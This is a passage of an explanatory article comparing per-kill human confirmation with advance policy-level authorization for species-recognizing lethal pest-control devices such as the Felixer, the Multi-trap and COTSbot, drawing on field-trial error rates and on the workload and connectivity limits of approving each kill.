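# Approving each kill or approving the device: human authorization of automated lethal wildlife control

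## What are the two ways of authorizing a lethal device?

A species-recognizing device is a trap or poison dispenser that fires only when its sensors and software class the animal in front of it as a target. Conservation agencies and community groups use such devices to kill introduced predators, mostly in New Zealand and Australia. New Zealand aims to rid itself of rats, stoats, ferrets, weasels and possums by 2050, but the head of the Predator Free New Zealand Trust thinks the country still lacks the tools to do it (RNZ, *NZ innovators using artificial intelligence traps in conservation fight against pests*, 2025). In Australia the main concern is the feral cat. *The bush turkey among the cats* (Reardon-Smith, 2025), an essay based on fieldwork with Australian rangers, gives an estimate that cats there kill 2.5 billion native animals a year.

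An ordinary kill trap has a mechanical trigger and kills whatever sets it off. Designers therefore make it hard to enter, which protects native birds and pets but also deters some predators. On Waiheke, a New Zealand island with around 1,800 such traps, the remaining stoats have had ample opportunity to encounter the wooden boxes and avoid them. Recognition software lets makers build a more open trap because the software, rather than the box, protects other animals.

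Someone still has to authorize the killing, in one of two ways. Under per-kill confirmation, a person must approve each kill before the device acts. Under policy-level authorization, a person or body approves in advance the device, the target species, the area, the period and the confidence threshold, which is the minimum score at which the software treats an animal as a target. The device then kills without further approval. A non-target is any animal, person or object that the device is not meant to kill.

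### How the Multi-trap and the Felixer work

The Multi-trap, made by the New Zealand company Critter Solutions, is fixed to a tree, and users select the target species, such as rats or stoats. A processor in the trap runs image-recognition software on the camera's pictures and readings from other sensors, without needing a network connection. Research lead Helen Blackie describes this as the trap thinking for itself, which overstates what the software does. According to Predator Free NZ's *Can AI help catch the last stoat?*, the software must identify a target species three times, each time meeting a confidence threshold that the user sets, usually around 95%. It also checks whether the animal's position allows a humane kill. If both conditions are met, the trap fires within fractions of a second, then resets itself. Blackie describes single traps that killed several rats and possums within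 hours.

The rule of three may be weaker than it looks. If each identification had a 5% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, all three would be wrong about once in 8,000 times. But a confidence score is the software's own output, not a measured error rate, and errors will tend to occur together when three pictures show one animal in the same bad light. Blackie gave RNZ an example of a hard case, which is telling a black cat from a black possum. In Australia, the cat is a pest and the possum is protected.

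The Multi-trap also has a camera-only mode, in which it records what it would have done but cannot kill. The traps on Waiheke spent several months in this mode collecting data on local wildlife. Frank Lepera, who runs the stoat operation there, says the software never mistook a non-target animal, such as the weka, a flightless native bird, for a target during that period. This is encouraging, but he doesn't say how many weka visited the traps, so it isn't a measurement of the software's accuracy.

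Users also have to choose target species that the mechanism can kill humanely. As of October 2025, the New Zealand Department of Conservation's *Animal welfare and trapping* lists the Multi-trap as having passed humane-kill tests for ship rats, Norway rats, stoats, ferrets, possums and mice. It lists no pass for feral cats, although Critter Solutions' traps were already killing feral cats in Australia by January 2025.

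The Felixer, from the Australian company Thylation, is a solar-powered unit that stands beside a track or fence and squirts a dose of poison gel onto the flank of a passing cat. It needs no bait. The cat licks off the gel while grooming itself and dies. The poison is 1080 (sodium fluoroacetate), which many native Australian animals tolerate far better than cats do. Each dose is 8 milligrams. A unit holds 20 cartridges, according to the *Feral cat management tool*, a guide from Australia's Centre for Invasive Species Solutions (CISS).

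Older Felixers identify cats using LiDAR sensors, which measure distance with laser light, rather than images. The sensors are set at several heights. Wayne, Chambers and colleagues (2023) explain in *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23* that algorithms classify a passing animal as a cat, a fox or a non-target from the combination of beams it blocks, taking into account its size, speed and angle of approach. An animal that moves too slowly or is tall enough to block the top sensor is classed as a non-target. Newer units add a camera with image-recognition software that works with the LiDAR. Both kinds photograph whatever crosses the beams, and a pet can wear a Bluetooth tag that deactivates the unit when the pet comes near.

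Western Australia's Feral Cat Working Group counts more than 180 Felixers in use or on trial across Australia. State scientists ran the camera-equipped model in the south-western forests for just over a year across 2025 and 2026. Page reports in *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* that cat activity fell, but the scientists are still analysing the data.

### The chain of decisions behind one death

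The fullest field trial of the Felixer shows which decisions people make and which they leave to the device. In *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*, Pedler, Read and colleagues (2024) ran up to nine units over 30 months in Sturt National Park, in the Strzelecki Desert of New South Wales. Two days after its release, one cat wearing a satellite collar walked past a Felixer, which photographed it and fired gel at it. Staff found its body about 250 metres away, with pink dye from the gel still on its right side.

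That death stemmed from the site managers' goal of establishing bilbies, burrowing bettongs and western quolls, three threatened marsupials, outside the fully fenced havens where they are safe from cats. The managers designed the 10,400-hectare zone where the collared cat died to be leaky, so that the marsupials would meet a few cats and natural selection would favour warier individuals. Deciding how many cats to kill therefore already required a fairly subtle judgement.

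The target species came next. These were cats and foxes, but not dingoes, which passed the units 52 times without being fired at. Then came the device, which the managers used alongside a professional shooter. The threshold followed. The LiDAR models have no percentage to set but offer a "conservative" mode and a less strict "standard" mode, and the state's National Parks and Wildlife Service allowed only the conservative one for the first 24 months. The area came after the threshold. Cats follow fences, and in the first year units beside a fence fired at 10.5 cats per 100 trap-nights, compared with 2.0 for units on tracks away from fences.

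Arming is the last step before the device works alone. An authorized person loads the poison cartridges, and until then the Felixer can only take photographs. Rangers work hard at this stage. Reardon-Smith watched a ranger in the Queensland rainforest drag a shovel over wet earth repeatedly until he was sure the ground was level. She reports that practitioners usually leave a unit in camera-only mode for several months, until it stops misidentifying the local animals.

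People make all the decisions up to this point, but none concerns a particular cat. Then a cat crosses the beams (detection), the software labels it (classification) and the unit squirts its gel (firing). People are next involved at inspection. In the Sturt trial, staff collected the photographs on USB drives and went out to find an animal when its collar had not moved for more than 12 hours.

| Link | Per-kill confirmation | Policy-level authorization |
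| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal of control | Person | Person |
| Target species | Person | Person |
| Device | Person | Person |
| Threshold | Person | Person |
| Area and period | Person | Person |
| Arming | Person | Person |
| Detection | Device | Device |
| Classification | Device labels the animal, person accepts or rejects the label | Device |
| Firing | Device, after a person approves | Device |
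| Inspection | Person | Person |

The columns differ in only two rows. Per-kill confirmation still requires someone to choose the species, place and threshold in advance, but it adds a human decision when an individual animal is in front of the device. Under policy-level authorization, the device shoots an animal that scores above the threshold, while under per-kill confirmation it sends a request to a person, who may refuse.

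Neither the Multi-trap nor the Felixer requires a person to approve each kill. The Felixer as built could not wait for approval. In the Sturt trial, a software fault delayed one firing by 60 milliseconds, and the gel missed the cat. No person can assess a photograph and respond that quickly, so per-kill approval needs a device that holds the animal first, or an animal that stays where it is.

### "In", "on" and "out of" the loop

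Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into three groups by their level of human control. With a human in the loop, the robot selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts under the supervision of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires without human input.

Per-kill confirmation is clearly "in the loop". Policy-level authorization is harder to classify because the answer depends on which process counts as the loop. Principles into Practice's *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card for people who work on British military AI, gives the example of an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches the missile, which then finds the aircraft with its own radar and steers itself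 towards it. A human is in the loop if the loop includes the launch, but not if it covers only the guidance. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, makes the same point with a car's adaptive cruise control. A driver who switches it on and steers is in the loop of driving the car, but only on the loop of keeping the distance to the car ahead.

A Felixer is like the missile. The ranger who loads the cartridges is in the loop of running a cat-control programme, but is out of the loop when the unit classifies a cat and fires. The ranger is not even on that loop as a supervisor, since in the Sturt trial the pictures stayed on a USB drive until someone collected them. Reardon-Smith argues that the Felixer does not take the human out of the loop, and she is right about the programme. People exercise real control when they level and wire the unit and run it for months in camera-only mode. But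 they do not decide whether to kill any particular animal, and the two forms of authorization differ only in whether a person makes that decision.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, also objects that "in the loop" sets no minimum quality for what the human does there. Human Rights Watch had already counted a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a human on the loop, if the supervision is so limited that it makes no difference. It cited another Army lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, who wrote that rubber-stamp oversight would not be effective. The same concern applies to per-kill confirmation, since the label doesn't specify how carefully anyone looks.

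### Specificity and precision

Approving a device in advance means approving an error rate, which could mean either of two different rates. Specificity is the share of non-target passes at which the device correctly does not fire. Precision is the share of firings that hit a real target. The counts from Pedler and colleagues give both. The "did not fire" cells and all of the third row were calculated from the published totals.

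| What passed the device | Fired | Did not fire | All passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feral cats | 292 | 852 | 1,144 |
| Foxes | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Everything else | 11 | 16,266 | 16,277 |
| Total | 304 | 17,121 | 17,425 |

Specificity is 16,266 out of 16,277, or 99.93%, the figure in the paper's abstract. Precision is lower, since 12 of the 304 firings, about one in 25, hit something other than a cat. One of the 12 was a fox, which the Felixer also targets, so there were 11 errors, or about one in 28 firings. The errors were eight red kangaroos, one euro (a smaller kangaroo), one bilby and one tumbleweed in a dust storm.

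Both rates come from the same events, but they are far apart because the first divides the errors by everything that passed, and most of that looked little like a cat. Mice, hopping-mice, vehicles and wind-blown debris make up about 70% of the non-target passes (arithmetic). The same machine could have a noticeably worse specificity at a site with more cat-sized native animals and fewer mice. The kangaroos that the units fired at were all moving slowly on all fours, which made them long and low enough to trigger both side sensors. The units fired at 5 of 222 passing kangaroos (2.25%) in standard mode and 4 of 979 (0.41%) in conservative mode.

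The two LiDAR models fired at fewer passing cats in conservative mode (20 to 23%) than in standard mode (40 to 43%). The newer model with the camera fired at 44% of cats and at no non-targets, but it ran for only 601 trap-nights. The older models made about one wrong firing per 430 trap-nights. If errors fall at random, that rate implies about a one-in-four chance of no wrong firings in 601 trap-nights.

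No unit fired at a person in 273 human passes. This is reassuring, but with 95% confidence the result alone rules out only error rates above about 1% (calculated from the 273 passes). The case for human safety therefore has to rest mainly on the difference in shape between a person and a cat.

A firing also does not always kill. Units fired at satellite-collared cats nine times, and the cat survived three times. Of the 190 cats fired at in the trial's main phase, staff knew of 24 that survived, 18 of them because someone had loaded too few capsules. Firings at non-target animals probably did even less harm. Pedler and colleagues calculate that an average female red kangaroo would have to swallow ten cartridges to reach the dose that kills half of such animals, and they think it unlikely that any non-target animal was harmed. This is convincing for the kangaroos, but the safety margin is smaller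 for an adult bilby, which would reach the equivalent dose for its species at one and a half cartridges.

Two of the paper's authors, John Read and Katherine Moseby, hold shares in Thylation, which Read founded. The paper declares this and states that neither helped collect or analyse the Felixer data.

The difference between specificity and precision is clearest in the smallest part of the trial. Twice, staff moved Felixers into a 2,000-hectare fenced haven to kill a single cat that had got in. The units there recorded 1,901 passes, seven of them by a cat, and fired twice, once at the cat and once at a bilby, one of the animals the fence was there to protect. These counts give a specificity of 99.95% and a precision of 50%. Judged by specificity alone, the device did slightly better in the haven than in the trial as a whole. Two firings are far too few to estimate a rate from, but precision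 tends to fall as cats become scarce, because there are fewer correct firings while bilbies and kangaroos keep walking past as before.

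## Where does a person already approve each capture or kill?

Some animals stay in place long enough for a person to approve the kill, unlike a cat passing a Felixer. A starfish barely moves, so a robot can wait beside it for approval. Corn will keep a pig under a trap for a while, and the closed trap holds it until someone arrives. Researchers have tried human confirmation with both animals.

### A robot that injects starfish

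The crown-of-thorns starfish is native to the Great Barrier Reef and eats coral. Small numbers do little harm, but outbreaks can strip a reef. Divers control the starfish by injecting it with poison, and for years they had to inject each one more than ten times. In 2014 James Cook University released an agent based on bile salts that kills with a single injection. According to *Eliminating invasive reef species*, from Queensland University of Technology (QUT), that advance led the university's roboticists to return to the idea of a robot that could inject the starfish. Matthew Dunbabin and Feras Dayoub built it and named it COTSbot, after the starfish's initials.

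COTSbot follows a planned path about 1.1 metres above the coral, where its cameras work best, but its injecting arm reaches only 0.9 metres. Dunbabin explains in ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish* that when the software detects a starfish, the robot drops, injects it and rises again in about five seconds. It carries enough bile salts for about 200 injections on a dive of up to eight hours. Over a full dive, that is one injection about every two and a half minutes on average, slow enough for a person to look at every starfish.

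After the starfish-killing robot's first sea trials, in Moreton Bay near Brisbane, QUT (2015) announced that a person would verify each identification before the robot could inject, and that autonomous work would follow in December. Trials on the reef followed the same order. Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous underwater vehicle designed to destroy harmful starfish successfully deployed* (2016) reports that researchers watched the robot's camera images through a tether to a boat with WiFi, checked every starfish the software had found and approved each injection. Once they judged that the robot worked well under supervision, they let it inject without approval while they monitored it. When the software had low confidence in an identification, the robot photographed the object for a person to check later.

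QUT's accounts of the trials don't say how many injections were approved or refused, so it is hard to tell how good the robot was when the researchers stopped approving them. *New killer robot set to destroy pests on the Great Barrier Reef* (Ticha, 2016) quotes the developers describing detection as "extremely precise" and "consistently reliable", and reports that they aimed to avoid any false positives. IEEE Spectrum's *Poison-Injecting Robot Submarine Assassinates Sea Stars to Save Coral Reefs* announced the developers' conference paper for a meeting in 2015, before the reef trials had finished, so that paper cannot provide the missing figures.

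QUT does report 99.4% accuracy, which Scientific American's *A Starfish-Killing, Artificially Intelligent Robot* traces to laboratory tests. The team did part of the laboratory work on a floor covered with stickers, which they had printed from divers' photographs after the software learned to reject 3D-printed starfish. That was a sensible way to practise, but identifying starfish is easier on a floor than on a reef. Scientific American describes the 99.4% as how often the robot correctly identified its target, which may mean the share of starfish it found. A robot could find nearly every starfish and still inject many other things, so the figure doesn't establish specificity or precision.

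This is a pity, because having a person confirm each kill for a period produces an estimate of precision with little extra work. Each approval or refusal is a check on one of the robot's requests. If the researchers had approved 300 injections and refused none, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the robot's requests were wrong, assuming that they judged each one correctly and that conditions stayed the same. To find out how many starfish the robot missed, someone would have had to review the rest of the video, since the robot sends no request for an animal it fails to detect.

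The developers had a decent reason to accept less evidence than a poison trap on land would need. Dunbabin says the injection affects nothing on the reef except the starfish. If he is right, a mistaken injection does little more than waste a dose. Mechanical damage is more likely, because a needle that misses can lodge in the coral, and a diver then has to free it. For the same reason, the team did not think a starfish deep in the coral was worth injecting.

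RangerBot, the successor, has no tether. In QUT's *Robot reef protector sees a new way to check Great Barrier Reef* (2018), Dunbabin explains that the robot can inject "once the identification is confirmed", which leaves open whether a person or the software confirms it. Other descriptions suggest that the software does. In Smithsonian magazine's *Sea-Star Murdering Robots Are Deployed in the Great Barrier Reef*, Dunbabin says an operator would pick up a tablet, plan a mission and press play. QUT's *Restoring our reefs and oceans* lists tethers and "human-in-the-loop operation" as limitations of commercial underwater vehicles that RangerBot removes. This is policy-level authorization, in which the operator sets the place and time and leaves the choice of starfish to the robot. The decision to remove the tether was probably also the decision to remove the confirming person, since radio carries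 poorly through seawater and a robot without a cable has no easy way to send live pictures.

RangerBot could show what happens when people stop confirming each kill, but there is little sign that anyone has used it to kill many starfish. At its launch in August 2018 it still needed approvals to work on the reef, and QUT's later descriptions give at least as much space to spreading coral larvae and monitoring as to killing starfish. Dunn (2024), in *Crown of Thorns Starfish On the Great Barrier Reef*, found no online video of COTSbot or RangerBot injecting a starfish, and no mention of RangerBot giving injections after 2018. Her search was not independent, because she works with a company that makes piloted underwater drones, a rival technology, and her article was a draft under peer review. QUT maintains that COTSbot has been proven to kill starfish without damaging the reef.

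Divers still kill the starfish, and a diver decides about each one at arm's length. Dunn cites marine park authority figures showing that divers killed 50,227 starfish in 16,657 hours between 2023 and 2024, or one every 20 minutes. Recognizing a starfish takes seconds, so divers must spend nearly all of that time on other things, mainly searching. A robot that searched on its own and requested approval before each injection could save most of the labour while leaving the decision to a person. Even a full minute of attention to each request would take only a twentieth of the time a diver spends per starfish, although this leaves out the boat, its crew and the waiting between requests.

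### Pig traps that a person closes by phone

A person decides when to close a phone-operated trap for wild pigs. The pigs live in sounders, groups of sows and their young. An ordinary corral trap often catches only part of a sounder, because the gate shuts when the first pig touches a trip wire. The pigs left outside go on breeding and may avoid traps afterwards.

Gaskamp, Gee and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Corral Traps, Drop Nets and Suspended Traps*, tested an early version in southern Oklahoma. They hung a floorless steel cage, 4.9 metres square, about a metre above a pile of corn. A webcam and a laptop detected movement and sent an alert to the trapper's phone. The trapper could then switch on infrared lights, watch live video and send the signal that dropped the cage. The software detected only movement, so the trapper had to identify and count the pigs.

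The team compared this suspended trap with corral traps and with drop nets, which a person nearby releases by remote control. They removed 601 pigs between 2010 and 2012.

| Trap | What triggers it | Pigs removed | Person-hours per pig | Share of estimated population removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corral trap | A pig touches a trip wire | 60 | 2.3 | 48.5% |
| Drop net | A person on site | 296 | 1.9 | 85.7% |
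| Suspended trap | A person watching remotely | 245 | 0.64 | 88.1% |

On these figures, trapping was faster when a person decided each capture, but the human decision may not be the reason. The suspended trap also had no ground-level fence to deter pigs, and it took 0.76 person-hours to set up, compared with 2.6 for the corral trap. The team used it in a later year and partly on a different ranch. The 48.5% figure for corral traps is also uncertain, because it averages 60.6% in 2010 with 36.4% in 2011, and the 2011 figure comes from one ranch where the traps removed four of an estimated 11 pigs.

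The 0.64 hours also exclude the time people spent watching video, which the team did not record. The suspended traps made their catch in 30 drops, so people would have had to watch for more than 13 hours per successful drop to cancel the traps' advantage over the corral trap (calculated from the totals). Gaskamp and colleagues considered the actual viewing time minimal. Two of them hold patents on trapping systems, so an independent comparison would be useful.

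In *Assessing whole-sounder removal versus traditional control*, Kilgo, Vukovich and colleagues (2023) compared two methods of removing pigs at the Savannah River Site, a large US government property in South Carolina. They randomly assigned ten areas of 20 to 36 square kilometres to one of the methods for two years. In five areas, staff used cameras to learn which pigs belonged to each sounder, or social group, then closed or dropped a trap remotely when the whole group was inside. In the other five, contractors used ordinary traps, hunted with dogs and shot pigs they came across.

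Whole-sounder trapping removed 976 pigs and traditional control removed 472. After one year, pig density had fallen by 53% in the whole-sounder areas and by 33% in the traditional-control areas, where the fall was not statistically significant. This favours the human-triggered traps, but a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in the other do not show that the groups differ. The 90% intervals for the two densities after the first year overlap considerably, and results under traditional control ranged from a 64% fall in one area to a 115% rise in another. The size of the groups caught is clearer evidence, averaging five pigs in whole-sounder traps and 2.3 in traditional traps. One would expect this difference if the person triggering the trap waits for more pigs to enter, which a trip wire can't do.

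Whole-sounder removal gave the better result but took more work, with 1,038 hours of staff time against 540 hours of contractor time for traditional control. A user-operated trap cost between $4,600 and $8,800, before shipping and the mobile data plan. Kilgo and colleagues conclude that traditional trapping was the more efficient use of labour, at 1.82 pigs per person-hour against 0.69. However, dividing their total pigs by total hours gives 0.87 for traditional control and 0.94 for whole-sounder removal, or about the same labour per pig. The published rates may be averages across areas, with a few very productive areas raising the traditional figure.

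The human trigger was again one difference among several. Whole-sounder crews scouted for one to two weeks and put out bait before trapping, which the contractors did not. If one pig refused to enter, the crews trapped the others and later shot the remaining pig from a tree stand. The crews were also Forest Service staff rather than contractors. Neither study compared the same trap and bait with and without a person at the trigger, so how much of the gain came from the person is unknown.

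In *Spatial behavior of socially isolated wild pigs (Sus scrofa) following sounder removal*, a study that trapped pigs in 2022 and 2023, an observer closed most of the gates while watching live footage. At other sites the researchers used a trip wire, but armed it only when the entire sounder was entering the trap reliably. They hung the wire 40 to 50 centimetres above the ground towards the back of the trap, where small pigs and other animals were less likely to set it off. A person still decided that the group was ready, but did so the evening before, and the pigs later triggered the trap themselves. This is a modest form of policy-level authorization, and a sensible one for an animal with regular habits.

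### Catching first and deciding afterwards

Pig traps capture pigs without killing them. In both the Oklahoma and South Carolina studies, someone went to the trap and shot the pigs with a small-calibre rifle. With a phone-operated trap, each death therefore follows two human decisions, one to close the trap on a group seen on a screen and one to shoot the animals from a few metres away. The first decision covers many animals at once. In Oklahoma, each drop caught about eight pigs on average, and the largest caught 30.

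With an ordinary corral trap, as with any live-capture trap, a person approves the kill but not the capture, and this requires no electronics. The trap catches whatever enters, and the person who comes to empty it identifies the animal and either kills it or lets it go. A cat with a collar, for example, can go home. An animal caught by mistake therefore spends a night in the trap but doesn't have to die. If the bilby and the cat that set off the Felixers in the Sturt havens had been in cages instead, a ranger could easily have told them apart.

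Live capture can distress the animal, and someone has to visit the trap. Gaskamp and colleagues describe noise and panic in corral traps after the gate shuts, and an animal caught in the evening may wait until morning. At Savannah River the contractors had to check their traps every day, and they drove 18,649 kilometres over the two years. The whole-sounder crews drove 8,280 kilometres, partly because their cameras showed them when a trap had caught something. Cameras can therefore make live capture cheaper and shorten the animal's wait, even if nobody uses them to trigger the gate. Getting the animal to enter at all is harder, and a Felixer can hit a cat that would never walk into a cage.

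Gaskamp and colleagues warn that traps triggered by animals are more likely to catch the wrong species, especially when baited with corn. The second look must sometimes save one of these animals, but neither their study nor the one by Kilgo and colleagues reports how many were released.

### What the person can take into account

Confirmation is useful in practice because a person can consider facts that the device was not built to use. A corral trap's trip wire responds to the same pressure whether the rest of the sounder is inside the trap or still outside. A trapper who has watched the sounder for two weeks knows that it has seven members and that one is missing tonight. Software that scores images for "cat" may give a neighbour's pet the same high score as a feral cat.

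Designers can build in some of these facts if they anticipate them. The Felixer already has a Bluetooth tag for pets, and a camera that counts pigs could close a gate once it counts seven. Such additions weaken the case for human approval where the same few exceptions recur, but they don't address exceptions nobody foresaw, such as a pet whose owner never fitted a tag.

The person must also be able to refuse without losing much, which is why confirmation suits starfish and baited pigs much better than passing cats. If a researcher hesitates over a starfish, it will still be there a minute later. If a trapper decides against dropping the cage, the pigs will probably return for the corn the next day, and the Savannah River crews would wait two weeks for a reluctant pig before trapping the others without it. A passing cat escapes if the person delays at all, just as it would if they refused.

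Even with pigs, someone has to be available to approve each capture. The observers in the 2022–23 study monitored their gates from five in the evening to six in the morning, and the Oklahoma trap depended on a mobile connection. One crew with a few traps can manage both the hours and the connection.

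## Could people approve every kill across thousands of traps?

Predator control across an island or a country needs far more devices than one crew can watch. Waiheke has about 1,800 mechanical traps, and Predator Free NZ reports that staff visit them at least once a fortnight. If a network of 5,000 species-recognizing devices sent a request to a person before every kill, someone would have to review each request, the connection would have to be able to carry a picture, and the answer would have to reach the device while the animal was still in range. Labour is the most obvious of these obstacles but probably the easiest to overcome.

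### How many hours of looking?

The time needed to approve kills each night is the number of devices multiplied by the requests each one sends per night and the seconds a person spends on each request. In the Felixer trial in Sturt National Park, Pedler and colleagues recorded 304 firings over 4,642 trap-nights (one trap-night is one device in place for one night), or 0.065 firings per trap-night. If each firing had instead been a request for approval, 5,000 devices would have sent about 330 requests a night at that rate. At 30 seconds each, one person could have answered them in 2.7 hours.

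The 30 seconds per request is a guess. It is plenty of time to tell a cat from a kangaroo in a clear photograph, but perhaps not to tell a black cat from a black possum. At a minute per request, reviewing would still take only five and a half hours.

What triggers a request matters much more. The Felixers fired at only about a quarter of the cats that passed. If a person checked each case, managers could relax the software's criteria and leave the person to reject the extra mistakes. Answering a request for every passing cat would take about 10 hours a night, plus time for the additional non-targets. Some of that effort would be wasted, because some of the cats were moving too fast or at the wrong angle for the gel to hit them. Checking everything that crossed the beams, including mice and windblown debris, would require looking at about 18,800 pictures a night. Even at 10 seconds a picture,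 that would take 52 hours, more than four people could do working without a break through a 12-hour night.

These rates come from a few devices in one desert. Chambers (2023) reports 6,221 detections and 2,445 trap-days for Felixers in the wetter southern forests of Western Australia. If the two totals cover the same period, that is about 2.5 detections per trap-day, somewhat fewer than in the desert.

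Rats and possums are more common than cats, so a network that targets them could send more requests. Landcare Research's *Animal pest monitoring and control methods for Waingake Bush*, advice on a New Zealand forest, recommends holding possums at a level comparable to 5% trap catch, or about five catches per 100 trap-nights. At that rate, 5,000 devices would send 250 requests a night, though the rate is a target for a well-controlled forest, not a measurement from a working network. Where animals are still plentiful, the best available figure is for pigs. *Trap evaluation to optimize wild pig removal efforts in remote settings* (Lavelle, Snow and colleagues, 2025) reports 162 captures in 713 trap-nights at baited traps in Hawaii.

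| Source of the rate | Requests per trap-night | Requests a night from 5,000 devices | Seconds per request | Hours of work a night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felixer firings, Sturt | 0.065 | 330 | 30 | 2.7 |
| Every cat passing a Felixer, Sturt | 0.25 | 1,230 | 30 | 10 |
| Everything passing a Felixer, Sturt | 3.8 | 18,800 | 10 | 52 |
| Everything passing a Felixer, Western Australian forests | 2.5 | 12,700 | 10 | 35 |
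| Possums at the Waingake target | 0.05 | 250 | 30 | 2.1 |
| Pig captures, Hawaii | 0.23 | 1,140 | 30 | 9.5 |

All of this assumes one request per animal rather than one per photograph, which in practice would mean far more requests. *Real-time alerts from AI-enabled camera traps using the Iridium satellite network* (Whytock, Suijten and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in Gabon of cameras that recognize elephants. Five cameras took 814 pictures in 72 camera-days. The team found the alerts a lot to interpret as they came in, and recommended sending one alert for each sequence of pictures, based on the most common label.

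### Nights and peaks

Someone has to be paid to stay awake all night for under three hours of work, because requests arrive when the animals move, which for most of these species is at night. Over a 12-hour night, 330 requests come to about one every two minutes, and handling them takes less than a quarter of the person's time. If the requests arrive at random, each one waits an average of only about four seconds behind earlier ones.

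Keeping one person at the screen every night of the year takes about 4,400 hours, or more than two full-time jobs. That is expensive for a community group, but the cost per kill is low. At an assumed wage of AUD60 an hour, each request would cost a little over AUD2, whereas Pedler and colleagues put the cost of the Felixers at AUD274 per cat in July 2023 and AUD597 in August, when there were fewer cats to fire at.

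At 30 seconds per request, one person can answer at most 120 an hour, more than four times the average rate of 27. That would be enough to handle variation like that in the Sturt trial, where the number of cats fired at fell from 24 in July to 11 in August. But one person could not keep up during the first weeks of a campaign against rats, when a self-resetting trap can kill several animals within hours. If 5,000 devices averaged one request each per night, one person would need 42 hours to answer a single night's requests. Managers could bring in extra people for those weeks or switch on the devices in stages.

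A small project, by contrast, would need someone on call all night to handle very few requests. Nine Felixers firing at the Sturt rate would send about one every two nights. Several projects could share a monitoring centre, as firms do with burglar alarms, but its staff wouldn't know which cats belong to neighbours.

### The animal leaves before the answer comes

More staff can't solve the delay. A passing cat is in range for seconds, and a person's answer takes far longer, even with good equipment. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes software that classifies pictures from mobile-network cameras on the field team's own computer and emails an alert. In bench tests, the alert left about six seconds after the upload finished, but an upload over a weak signal can take tens of seconds. The software now waits until the file has stopped growing, because an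 early version opened a 40-second upload after one second, found no animal in the fragment and sent no alert. TrailGuard AI, a camera that recognizes tigers and people with its own processor, delivers a notification about 30 seconds after being triggered, according to Fergus's comparison of systems.

The person then has to notice the message, look at the picture and reply, and the reply has to travel back. Even a fast exchange would take about a minute, and by then a cat walking at one metre a second would be 60 metres away. Faster networks will shorten the upload, but the few seconds a person needs to respond would still be too long for a Felixer.

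A lure might keep a possum at a trap for a minute or more. Per-kill confirmation could then work if a person approved the kill and the software chose when to trigger the trap, since a trap like the Multi-trap must still check that the animal is in the right position when the approval arrives. But a lure does not hold an animal that is only walking past.

A person could also approve killing a cat after it passes a device, which would then fire the next time that cat came by. Cats do return, and the one that entered the fenced haven in Sturt walked past Felixers six times before one fired at it on the seventh. But the device would have to recognize the same cat, and Pedler and colleagues could not tell most of their cats apart in photographs because so many were grey tabbies. If the device could identify the approved cat only as a grey tabby, the approval would cover any grey tabby that passed.

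### Signal, power and price

Many of the places that most need predator control have no mobile signal. Lavelle and colleagues could not use phone-operated pig traps in a fenced block of mountain rainforest of about eight square kilometres because it had no coverage. They used 34 traps that needed no signal: corrals and boxes with trip wires, and nets that more pigs could enter after the first. In three campaigns they caught and shot 435 pigs, and they estimate that the population fell by 82%. People visited the traps every day, so they still decided on each death at the trap rather than by phone.

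New Zealand is building radio networks for traps in remote areas. *Predator Free 2050 science and innovation*, a list of projects supported by the Department of Conservation, includes a link for traps and cameras beyond mobile coverage that uses LoRaWAN, a long-range, low-power radio system, and leg-hold traps that report in real time over a separate long-range network. The NZ Herald describes an AI trap for possums, rats and stoats that reports its kills through a mesh of radio nodes in rugged country.

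These links mostly carry short reports that something has happened. Confirmation requires a picture, and a LoRaWAN message holds at most about 240 bytes, so even a small 20-kilobyte photograph would take more than 80 messages. The mobile network can easily carry pictures where there is coverage. One of the AI cameras described in DOC's *New AI predator detection tools available* (2024) already uploads its thermal recordings to a server and notifies users when software on the server detects a predator.

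Satellites reach almost everywhere, but sending pictures by satellite was too expensive, so the Gabon system sent only a label, such as "elephant", with the time and place. In the field test, 82% of the pictures labelled as elephants did show elephants, but a person who received only the labels could not have known which were wrong.

The expense may be manageable if the device sends a picture only when it requests approval for a kill. At the Felixer's firing rate, each device would send one picture every 15 nights. Whytock and colleagues suggest a similar system, in which the user receives a picture's label and can then ask for the picture itself.

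Their results on speed and reliability are less encouraging. The median delay between taking a picture and receiving the alert was 7.35 minutes, and just over half of the alerts arrived within 15 minutes. At one badly placed station the median was more than five hours, and some alerts took days. Of the 814 alerts, 226 never arrived. Dense canopy blocked 72, and the other 154 were lost when a fault in the charging circuit let a battery run flat after six days. The team later fixed that fault, so a mature system would probably lose fewer than the 28% of alerts lost here.

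Part of the delay arises because the small computer beside the camera shuts down between pictures to save power and has to restart before it can fetch and classify a new one. A device that needed an answer in seconds would have to keep its computer and modem on, which requires a larger battery or solar panel. Felixers already have trouble with power. The three models in the Sturt trial lost an average of 15 to 18% of their nights to faults, and charging problems were the main cause in the two newer models.

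An open device that waits for approval does nothing if a message is lost. This is safe for non-target animals, but it lets predators escape. If a network lost 28% of its requests, it would miss more than a quarter of its possible kills, even if people approved every request they received.

The price of a connection matters more for cheap traps than for expensive ones. The Gabon hardware cost about €1,185 per station, plus €22.50 a month to run. At those prices, giving each of 5,000 devices its own satellite link would cost €5.9 million at the start and €1.35 million a year. Felixer projects could probably afford such links, since running up to nine of the devices cost AUD219 a day in the main phase of the Sturt trial. For a spring trap in a wooden box, the connection could easily cost more than the trap. Sharing a radio hub among traps would lower the price.

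Connections can also save money, because staff don't have to visit traps that are reported empty. Predator Free NZ's *Remote monitoring of traps* describes the investment as worthwhile for large networks with long-lasting bait and low catch rates. Operators of such networks may want connections anyway, and confirmation would then need only the extra capacity for pictures.

### Holding the animal until someone answers

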